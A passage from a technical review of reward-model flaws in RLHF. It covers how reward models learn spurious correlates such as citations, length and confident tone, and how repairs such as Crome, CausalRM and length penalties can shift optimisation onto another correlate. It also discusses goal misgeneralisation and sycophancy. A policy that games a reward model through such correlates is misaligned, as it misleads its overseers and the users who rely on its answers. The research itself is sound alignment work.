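The first repair assumes that the developer already suspects that the model rewards citation, that raters label the new pairs correctly, and that the answers in each pair differ only in correctness and citation. If raters prefer wrong answers because they have citations, the same pairs remove correctness from the score instead of citation. If the correct answers in the new pairs are longer, citation keeps some weight and length gains more. A long, wrong, uncited answer then scores 0.89, while a short, correct, uncited one scores 0.56.

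Building the pairs in the second row requires less knowledge than building those in the first. The developer takes a correct answer and makes it false without changing anything else. Nobody has to know that citation is the problem, as long as the edit leaves the citations unchanged.

### Constructed pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* applies this idea to chatbots in a method called Crome. The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and extended it in five steps:

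1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read a question with its two answers and named five qualities that should decide between them.
2. For each quality, it listed features of an answer that would raise or lower it.
3. It rewrote the preferred answer to be worse in one quality, and the rejected answer to be better in one quality, under instructions to change nothing else. Each rewrite formed a new pair with its original, and the label favoured the better version.
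4. The researchers attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them as ties, since neither answer was any use there.
5. A reward model trained on the original data judged the new pairs, and the researchers kept those where its predicted probability was more than 0.2 away from the label.

The resulting dataset was about 3.5 times as large as the original. Ordinary pairs contribute the usual loss. A tie contributes

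−½ × [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table gives percentage accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs by mixing answers from different questions.

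| Training | New UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, difficult chat | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

On new pairs from the original source, the three models are nearly equal and Crome is slightly the worst, so these results alone give no reason to prefer it. Crome's gains appear on data from other sources, where the correlations in the original data may not hold. The gains were larger for models that read both answers together and pick one. In that format, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench against 82.5% for RRM, with most of the gain in safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). On difficult chat, however, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons across base models and formats.

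The researchers also had reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt. GPT-4 preferred the Crome model's choice in 45% of cases and the plain model's in 22%, and called the rest ties. The researchers had told GPT-4 to put content before style, but a language model that shares the rubric writer's idea of quality is not an independent judge.

A reward model that gives a bonus for citations only when the answer is on topic would satisfy all the ties, because no answer is on topic under an unrelated question. The paper similarly describes the ties as teaching a model that bullet points deserve reward only if the content is relevant. In the citation example, the wrong answers are also on topic, so the model has to learn the difference between truth and citation from the edits in step 3. Still, every version of Crome that included some kind of tie outperformed one trained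 with edits alone.

### What the rubric writer brings in

The quality of the edits is limited by how well the language model identifies what matters. In one worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the rubric weights accuracy at 30%, completeness at 25%, clarity at 20%, format at 15% and conciseness at 10%. The paper elsewhere gives formatting as a standard example of a spurious feature, but format deserves some weight here because the user asked for a table. However, the rubric also credits an introductory sentence under format, which is harder to defend.

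The edits in the same example change more than one quality. To make the preferred answer less clear, the language model deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about deforestation. This makes the clearer version longer and more complete too, so training on the pair rewards clarity, length and completeness together. This edit and eight of the other nine passed a further check by a language model.

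The preferred answer also states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. The rubric did not flag this error, and the version edited to be less accurate replaces it with the claim that cleared land warms the planet by becoming smoother. The pair therefore partly trains the reward model to prefer a plausible false claim to a silly one.

A similar mistake could undo the repair in the citation example. The prompt for step 2 shows the language model which answer the rater accepted. If every accepted answer cites a source, the model may list citing a source among the things that raise accuracy, despite an instruction to leave out "non-causal heuristics". Its accuracy edits would then remove the truth and the citation together. The lead in the new pairs would again be a + 2b, so they would add no information that separates accuracy from citation.

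Replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, reduced Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench from 5.3 points to 2.6. The researchers take the remaining gain as a sign that the method does more than transfer knowledge from the model that writes the rubrics. That seems right, but the drop suggests that this knowledge matters a good deal.

The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so a developer would not need to list the spurious features. The proof assumes that editing a quality never changes a spurious feature, but the researchers acknowledge that real edits do change some, as the clarity edit changed length.

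### Reasons given with a preference

A rater who explains a choice supplies something the label lacks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses such explanations to train reward models for simulated robots, in a method called ReCouPLe. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list of numbers, θ, and the rater's reason into another, ψ. A trainable network turns the robot's attempt into a third list of the same length, φ, and the score is φ · θ. ReCouPLe treats the reason as a direction and splits the attempt's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder:

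aligned part = ((φ · ψ) / |ψ|²) × ψ, remainder = φ − aligned part.

If ψ is (1, 0) and φ is (3, 4), the part of φ aligned with ψ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). With θ = (1, 1), the score is 7. The reason accounts for 3 of those points, and the remainder contributes the other 4.

Training fits the Bradley-Terry formula using only the aligned part of each attempt's score. A strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises any difference between the two attempts' remainders, so that the remainder cannot explain the choice. A looser version requires only that the aligned parts differ by more than the remainders do. Another term limits the aligned part's share of the score to keep the remainder from vanishing.

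In the main test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking tasks and blue for placing tasks. The reason for choosing it was always that it was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours.

The network that produces φ has to learn where to put each attempt, and at the outset it could put red cubes along the direction for "larger". The second task discourages this because both tasks share one reason and hence one direction. A network that put red along that direction would get the placing task wrong, unless it also learned to tell the tasks apart. A model without reasons can learn red for picking and blue for placing. On this reading, the reason gives the learner the information that the two tasks share a standard, so the pairs from each task serve as discriminating cases for the other.

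The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right attempt after the swap. The first two columns cover models trained on two tasks with numerical descriptions of the scene, and the last two cover models trained on four tasks with camera images. The plain model learned each task separately.

| Reward model | Picking | Placing | Picking, images | Pulling, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
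| Plain Bradley-Terry, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, several tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Reasons added as an extra loss | 62.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The model that scored 5.3% ranked every test pair correctly with the original colours, so it had learned to rank almost entirely by colour rather than size. ReCouPLe did not outperform the plain model in every comparison. With numerical inputs and four tasks, its strict version scored 86.0% on pulling, about the same as the plain model.

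Not every label needs a reason. The strict version still scored 78.3% on picking when only a quarter of the pairs had one. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%, and doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%, while the methods without the split barely improved with more data. Removing the penalty on the remainder lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%, so the direction alone is not enough.

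The strict version suits data in which one reason governs every choice. Another test used four or five reasons per task, with background colour as the correlate. With the backgrounds swapped, a plain model scored 23.3% and 11.3% on two pushing tasks, the strict version 71.3% and 76.0%, and the looser version 79.3% and 90.0%.

All of these reasons came from the program that produced the labels, so they named a feature that actually favoured the chosen attempt. But a human rater impressed by a citation may sincerely report that the answer was accurate. If such reports are common, the network can represent citations along the direction labelled "accurate".

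### Questions for the designer

A learner could identify what its data leave open and ask about it, rather than rely on the data to contain the right pairs. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set that rates real cases of human happiness highly and real cases of pointless suffering poorly. A system could infer that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and build animatronics that proclaim it. The programmers never labelled an animatronic because they never thought of one. Soares concludes that a safe learner has to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no training data, and ask its operators about them.

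In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. They retell a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to classify them by brightness. A better learner would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and request a label for such a case.

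In the KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") framework, the learner keeps every hypothesis that the data leave plausible. If all of them give the same score for a new case, the learner uses that score. Otherwise, it requests a score from a person. In the citation example, a KWIK learner would score correct, cited answers confidently and request a score for the first correct answer without a citation. Under the framework's assumptions, the learner makes a limited number of requests and never makes a serious mistake.

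Soares also raises the main objection, which is that a learner may ask about trivial differences before important ones. It might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the learner can't infer this from the data.

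How serious this is depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features all coincide in the training data and exactly one is the intended concept. A question about a case with half of the features present rules out half of the candidates, so ten questions are enough if such cases exist. But suppose there are only ten features and the intended concept could be any rule for combining them. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and an answer about one doesn't help the learner predict the others. Taylor and colleagues report the same limit in the research they review, where efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets. The guarantee also requires that one of the hypotheses be right. A learner that considers only citation, length and tone will eventually become confident in a wrong hypothesis if the intended concept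 is something else.

Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people may already be able to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. Language models make this more practical than it was in 2015. Crome's first step is a version of this approach, in which a language model chooses a few dimensions worth labelling. This shortens the list of questions, but the choice then depends on the language model's judgement of what is relevant, including its mistakes.

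### Learning several hypotheses at once

Training a neural network normally produces one hypothesis, so a learner that makes queries needs a way to keep several. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues differed by chance and often shared errors. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), instead trains hypotheses to differ. It uses one network with several output heads. Every head has to fit the labelled data, but the heads also have to make different predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset that resembles the cases the system will encounter later.

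In one illustration, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head can become an animal classifier and another a background classifier, since both fit the labels. The method then selects the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, has a person label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

To make the heads differ, Lee and colleagues train them to be statistically independent on the unlabelled data, so that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing another's. They do this rather than reward disagreement because a head could disagree with another on every unlabelled image by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer.

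On Waterbirds, a test in which the type of bird usually matches the background, DivDis improved accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy by over 15%. In tests where the correlate matched the label in every training case, DivDis with 4 new labels outperformed two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels. These tests used image and text classifiers, not reward models.

The hard-question example suggests how the method might carry over. A correctness head and a citation head would disagree on the 45% of the starting policy's answers that are correct or cited but not both, so even a small unlabelled sample would reveal the difference. The two heads would also be close to independent, because 35% of answers are correct, 20% are cited and 5% are both, compared with the 7% expected under independence.

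However, independence does not guarantee that either head has the intended concept. One head might score citations and the other length. The new labels would then select the less bad of the two, and the procedure would not reveal that neither scores correctness. The unlabelled data must also include cases that separate the concept from its correlate, and these are easier to find among answers the policy already gives than among those it will give after training.

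### How rare discriminating cases can be

In the smallest-weights calculation, a single discriminating pair has the same effect as a thousand, because the weights must satisfy every pair. Ordinary training averages over the data, so a learner can do well on average while getting the rare cases wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how rare these cases can be before they stop affecting what a policy learns. Its policies were trained on a correct reward, so the failure it studies is goal misgeneralisation, not an error in a reward model.

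In the simplest task, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually earns the reward. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere separate the two goals, and the researchers varied the share of these mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In a second task, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In a third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and it may learn to collect keys for their own sake because chests usually outnumber keys.

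When mazes were drawn at random from a fixed mix, policies in the first and third tasks pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. In the second task, about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the policies only slightly more robust. An earlier study that the paper cites prevented the failure in a different game with a 2% share.

A theorem shows why a small share may not be enough. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy that fails completely in a share α of the mazes loses at most α on average. So if training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, the policy can still be pursuing the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε.

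In the study, an adversary replaces random sampling by selecting training mazes where the policy has high regret, meaning its result falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so mazes with the cheese away from the corner become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret will be within ε of the best result on any later mix of mazes.

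In practice, the result depended on how well the adversary could find mazes that separated the goals and measure regret in them. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every adversarial method worked when 1% of the mazes separated the goals. The most flexible method worked in all three tasks even when the share was 1 in 100,000, provided it was given the exact best result for each maze. When it had to estimate the best result from past attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the keys task, because the policy had seldom done well in the mazes that separated the goals and the method therefore underestimated their regret.

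These percentages probably do not transfer directly to reward models, but a similar threshold exists. If 1% of pairs separate correctness from citation and the labels are perfect, the best citation model has an average loss of about 0.056, while a correctness model can get close to zero. Training that stops above 0.056 can therefore still produce a model that relies on citation. At 0.1%, the figure is about 0.008. However, the Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to mistakes. A pair ranked wrongly by 5 points changes the scores about 148 times as strongly as one ranked correctly by 5 points, so a reward model may learn from rare cases that a policy trained on average reward would miss. In Crome, such cases are not rare, because the added pairs make up about 70% of the final data. Its filter also resembles the adversary in keeping the pairs that an earlier model got wrong.

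Searching for failures is safe only if the labels in the rare cases are right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in those cases, but note that real rewards may not be, which is a serious possibility with human raters. Suppose a reward model has learned correctness, and 5% of the labels favour flattering falsehoods. The model disagrees with the labels only on the mislabelled pairs. A method that seeks out high-loss pairs and trains on them more heavily would then teach it to prefer flattering falsehoods.

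## Removing a correlate from the score, and what replaces it

A developer may have a finished reward model with a known fault, such as a bonus for length or citations, and no budget for new pairs. Several methods try to remove the bonus from the score instead. Even when one works on the developer's test answers, a policy trained on the repaired score may learn to score well through a different correlate.

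### Subtracting the correlate

The simplest repair estimates how many points a feature adds and deducts them. A length penalty replaces the score r(y) with

r(y) − α × (length of y).

Shinoda and colleagues tested this on FsfairX with α set to 0.001, so every 1,000 characters lowered the score by one point. They also tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates a smooth curve for how the score varies with length and subtracts that curve from the score.

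On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, the penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 78% to 85% and the curve raised it to 86%. Accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer fell only from 95% to 93%. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, the curve left overall accuracy unchanged at 71%. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and rose from 50% to 80% on the hard pairs, where the worse answer does. The curve had replaced FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

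Lamparth and colleagues give subtraction a general form. They regress the score on a list of features over a chosen set of answers. If the regression gives feature i the weight g, the repaired score is

r(y) − g × (feature i of y).

On those answers, the repaired score has no weight on feature i, and the other weights are unchanged. Like any regression, this one cannot separate features that always coincide, so the training pairs in the citation example don't determine how much the developer should subtract.

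### Splitting the representation

Another approach restricts what the score can depend on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, present a method called CausalRM. It takes h, the list of numbers from which an ordinary reward model computes its score, and divides the information between two lists, one for "causal" factors and one for "non-causal" factors such as length. It then computes the score from the causal list alone. Training has four aims:

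- The score has to predict the raters' choices, as usual.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal list keeps, which discourages it from storing anything unnecessary.
- A decoder has to rebuild h from the two lists together, so that the information ends up in one or the other.
- A second scorer, the adversary, tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal list, while the network that writes the list learns to make the adversary fail.

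The table gives percentage accuracies. In the last two rows, a policy trained on each reward model answers mathematics problems.

| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mathematics answers, same source as training | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Ranking mathematics answers, other sources | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Ranking dialogue answers, same source as training | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Ranking dialogue answers, other sources | 59.7 | 62.3 |
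| Trained policy's answers, same source as training | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Trained policy's answers, other sources | 83.1 | 89.6 |

The strongest rival method, GoalRM, came close in the last two rows, with 72.5% and 88.5%.

Yang and colleagues also planted a correlate by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. In testing, they added it to 30% of each group. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

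The training aims don't easily explain this robustness. The opening appeared only in the preferred answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%, so a model that predicts the labels as well as possible would use it. The opening would also be useful to the adversary, which pushes it out of the non-causal list and into the causal one. The limit on information may have helped. In the citation example, the same process would put citation on the causal list, because citation predicts every label.

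Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that this kind of split can recover the right variables under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate the text and can be determined from it. In their first theorem, the developer can observe a marker for the unwanted feature, such as whether an answer cites a source. Some hidden variables vary with the marker, and the rest are statistically independent of it. If every event that involves the first group becomes more or less likely as the marker changes, a learner can recover everything in the second group and nothing from the first. A reward model that uses only the second group then gives scores that do not depend on the marker.

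The independence condition is a problem in the citation example. Correctness varies with citation as closely as anything can, so the method would discard it along with citation. The theorem would still hold, but the reward model would lose the intended concept.

The second theorem requires several raters instead of a marker. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights have to vary enough between raters. A learner can then recover the variables that all the raters use. These are the right ones only if every rater cares about every relevant variable and no irrelevant variable influences them all. Ng and colleagues point out that an irrelevant factor used by every rater would be indistinguishable from a relevant one. For example, flattery stays in the score if all the raters like it.

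They tested only the version with a marker, using small language models (BERT and GPT-2). In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers in training but was a less reliable sign of correctness in testing. Their method's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews in training mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The worst accuracy was 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model did much worse than guessing, so it must have relied on the planted feature, but 60% is a modest score when guessing would get 50%.

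### Changing the model at scoring time

Shinoda and colleagues leave the reward model's weights alone and change some of its internal activity while it scores an answer. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. For each one, they look for the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with the feature over 500 RewardBench items. When the model scores a new answer, they hold those neurons at their median values. The comparison between two answers becomes

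r(y1, m) − r(y2, m),

where m is the same fixed set of values for both. A difference in length can then no longer affect the comparison through those neurons.

Fixing the neurons reversed FsfairX's ranking of the two answers in the autumn leaves example. The right answer now scored −3.0625 and the wrong one −3.1250, a 51.6% chance of winning for the right answer, which is still close to a tie. FsfairX's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 86.8%. On pairs with a shorter winner, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 85% under the length penalty. CIRM changed fewer than 0.1% of FsfairX's neurons, so a small effect is unsurprising.

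The effect on policies was sometimes larger. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B on these pairs. With a small reward model called GRM, CIRM raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 58.8% to 59.2%. A language model judged these comparisons, and they acknowledge that it may have similar biases to the reward models.

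CIRM assumes that neurons tracking a feature carry little other important information. This would be false if the feature coincided with correctness in the 500 items.

### What "causal" means here

These methods all use causal language, but they apply it to different things. Shinoda and colleagues study what causes the model's score, which they can test by changing a neuron. Yang and colleagues want to keep the causes of human preference. The designer wants to know what makes an answer good, which isn't quite the same as either.

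An answer's correctness can cause a rater to prefer it, because the rater checks the answer and finds that it is right. But correctness is part of being a good factual answer, as having three sides is part of being a triangle, and not a cause of the answer's being good. A cause can be kept from having its effect. For example, a tired rater may not check a correct answer, and so not come to prefer it. Nothing can keep a correct answer from being good in that respect.

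The difference affects which features a causal method keeps. If citations impress raters, adding one to an answer causes them to prefer it, and an experiment that added citations at random would confirm this. A method that keeps all the causes of preference would keep citations, along with flattery and anything else that predictably misleads raters.

A causal diagram can still represent true quality. Lamparth and colleagues draw one in which a feature is spurious if no arrow leads directly from it to the true reward. An arrow from correctness to the true reward then means that changing an answer's correctness, with its other features fixed, would change its quality. This is the same test that separated defining features from correlates in a cluster concept. But this arrow comes from the designer's definition of a good answer, and preference data cannot supply it. Lamparth and colleagues accept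 that such data leave the diagram partly undetermined, and they describe the common subtraction methods as associational because these remove a statistical association without establishing a cause.

### What takes citation's place

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is correct, cites a source and sounds confident, while the rejected answer does none of these. Correctness counts as 1, citation as 2 and confident tone as 1, so the differences between the two answers are (1, 2, 1). The smallest weights that give the preferred answer a lead of 1 are 1/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Multiplying each weight by its difference gives that feature's share of the lead.

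| Feature | Share of the lead | Share after retraining without citation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Citation | 4/6 | none |
| Confident tone | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When the developer deletes citation from the inputs and retrains, tone and correctness must together still produce a lead of 1 to fit the labels. The weight on each triples, from 1/6 to 1/2, because nothing in the labels distinguishes the two features.

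If the developer subtracts citation from the finished score without retraining, the other weights stay at 1/6 and the lead shrinks to 1/3. But if the developer then triples the score to make the labels as probable as before, tone again counts three times as much as it did in the original score.

Whether the repair helps depends on which answers the policy tends to give. For the earlier hard question, most cited answers were wrong. Suppose that half of the answers of each kind sound confident and that β is 0.2. Training on the original score gives correct answers 45% of the time and confident ones 70% of the time. Training on the repaired score raises these to 87% and 92%. The policy is right far more often, but 92% of its wrong answers also sound confident.

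Now take a question on which the starting policy cites only when it is right and sounds confident only when it is wrong.

| Answer | Starting policy | Trained on the original score | Trained without citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cited, hesitant | 20% | 89% | 24% |
| Correct, uncited, hesitant | 20% | 3% | 24% |
| Wrong, uncited, confident | 40% | 6% | 49% |
| Wrong, uncited, hesitant | 20% | 1% | 2% |

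The same repair now cuts the share of correct answers from 92% to 49% and makes confident errors common instead of rare. This outcome is indistinguishable from the previous one in the training pairs, because the repaired score and its lead are the same in both.

### Outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues call the second outcome reward bias substitution. Suppressing one correlate moves optimisation onto another, and true quality does not improve. They distinguish the audit distribution, which is the fixed source of answers on which a developer tests the reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, which is the answers a policy gives after training against that model.

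They call a feature spurious if average true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. A single-axis mitigation is any change that reduces the score's weight on one chosen feature, as measured on the audit distribution. They classify a mitigation by comparing the best policies for the original and repaired scores, using the same β and starting policy.

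| Change in true quality | Other spurious features keep their averages | Another spurious feature changes its average |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent failure to change anything | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The first question above is an example of a contaminated success, and the second is an example of a harmful substitution. Overcorrection happens either because the developer subtracts too much, which a smaller correction would fix, or because the feature was part of what made answers good, in which case any correction does some harm. Lamparth and colleagues add a class for repairs whose outcome depends on the audit distribution used to estimate the correction, for example on whether human raters or a language model labelled it.

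The right-hand column is broader than the word "substitution" suggests, because it includes falls in other spurious features as well as rises. If removing a citation bonus also made a policy less overconfident, the result would still count as contaminated in the table.

### Why a fixed test cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that four of these outcomes can be indistinguishable on an audit distribution. They construct four cases that share the same score, repair, features, true quality, β and audit distribution, and differ only in the starting policy. The repair is a success in one case, a contaminated success in another, a bias substitution in a third and an overcorrection in the fourth. Any measure computed from the audit distribution has the same value in all four, including ranking accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench and even a test that used each answer's true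 quality.

The construction treats features as numbers with a bell-shaped distribution and the score as a weighted sum of them. The best-policy formula then has a simple consequence. If the repair deletes a term a × citation from the score, the policy's average for any other feature changes by

−a × (covariance of that feature with citation) / β.

A feature's covariance with citation, measured in the starting policy's answers, is positive if the feature tends to appear with citations and negative if it tends to appear without them. Removing the reward for citations reduces both citations and the features that accompanied them. The following values, with a and β set to 1, produce the four outcomes when only correctness matters.

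| Covariance of citation with correctness | Covariance of citation with confident tone | Change in correctness | Change in tone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In this construction, the weight on tone never changes. The policy becomes more confident in two of the cases only because its cited answers had been less confident than its other answers.

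The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the audit distribution carries no information about the starting policy, as is normal for public benchmarks. If the audit answers came from the starting policy, a developer who knew their true quality could in principle weight each one by e^(r/β) and predict the result of training. In practice, the sample might contain none of the rare, high-scoring answers that training makes common.

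Tests based only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, even when the starting policy is known. A repair usually changes this scale, which affects the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

A companion theorem shows that a developer who has answers from both trained policies, their true quality and the list of spurious features can always tell which of the four outcomes occurred. This follows almost directly, since those three things define the outcomes.

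### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. An open Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers deducted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). They trained the model with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

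| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the changes rather than reinforcement learning in general.

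The harm is clear, but its cause is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation moved from length to confidence, which fits the finding that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But a phrase such as "I'm not sure" also uses tokens, so the penalty may have discouraged hedging directly, regardless of how the reward model scored it. Accuracy might have fallen because the model had less room to work out an answer. The researchers also chose the penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens rather than estimating the reward model's length bias, so part of the harm may be overcorrection. Results from one small model and one reward model cannot show how often a milder penalty would do the same.

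Other results suggest that the problem also occurs outside this set-up. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on GRM's choices, subtracting a length penalty from GRM's scores made the policy's answers 22% shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The curve method raised it to 0.62. Neither correction increased the number of exclamation marks when the choices came from FsfairX. A few extra exclamation marks also do little harm.

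### Published repairs, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the curve method on five reward models, using each to select the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled across all answers, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure, the method removed almost all of the length bias.

But a policy's answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. Among those, the four newer reward models all ended up penalising length, and in three the penalty was stronger than the original length bias. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models ended up favouring length, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two models and rose for two others. Shinoda and colleagues used the same method and found that FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's easy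 and hard pairs reversed, which is consistent with these results.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases in RLHF and direct preference optimisation. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve measured the trained policy and reported an improvement, but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the trained policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

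None of the 30 works reported enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation as the paper defines it, though some of the repairs may have been clean successes. A contaminated success would also have been useful to anyone who mainly wanted better answers.

### What the recommended test needs

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair by examining the answers it leads to. A developer would briefly train a policy on the repaired score, or use the repaired model to pick the best of several answers, and do the same with the original score. The developer's report should give the change in true quality and in the other spurious features (at least length, confidence and sycophancy), and the scale of the scores before and after the repair. It should cover at least two starting policies from different model families.

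This test would have caught the overconfident chatbot, but it requires a list of features to track. A policy that switched to restating the user's situation, a preference that RewardExplainer found, would pass if that feature were not on the list. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

Choosing the list requires evidence as well as imagination, because features can be correlated in unexpected ways. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. In other settings, sycophantic answers are often longer, so a length penalty that discourages sycophancy there may encourage it on posts like these.

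The test also compares only averages. If a policy became more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence might not change. No average is exactly the same for two real policies, so the developer has to decide how small a difference must be to ignore it.

Measuring true quality is harder, because the qualities that call for a learned reward model usually have no answer key like TriviaQA's. Another reward model or a language-model judge could be used instead, but it may reward the same correlates. If it scores confident answers higher, it will rate an overconfident policy as improved. Careful human experts are a better standard, and a test needs far fewer of their judgements than training does. But they can still make the predictable errors that produce sycophancy, and someone has to decide beforehand what they are judging. That decision also determines which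 features are spurious, since confidence is spurious only if sounding sure is no part of being helpful.

### What defenders of removal can answer

Developers of these methods can reply that they aim for a better policy, and that a repair can change other features and still achieve this. On the hard question above, removing citation nearly doubled the share of correct answers, and most developers would accept a more confident tone in exchange for that gain. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Fein and colleagues that deletes a direction from the model's representation, it still improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

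Some newer work also measures what happens after training. In CausalRM's mathematics experiments, the reward model's predictions and the policy's accuracy moved together throughout training, whereas accuracy declined under the rival reward models. Shinoda and colleagues counted all five of their features in the trained policies' answers and found that CIRM did not noticeably increase any of them. This is close to the recommended report, although it leaves out confidence and sycophancy. CIRM also removed little of the length bias, so another feature had little to replace.

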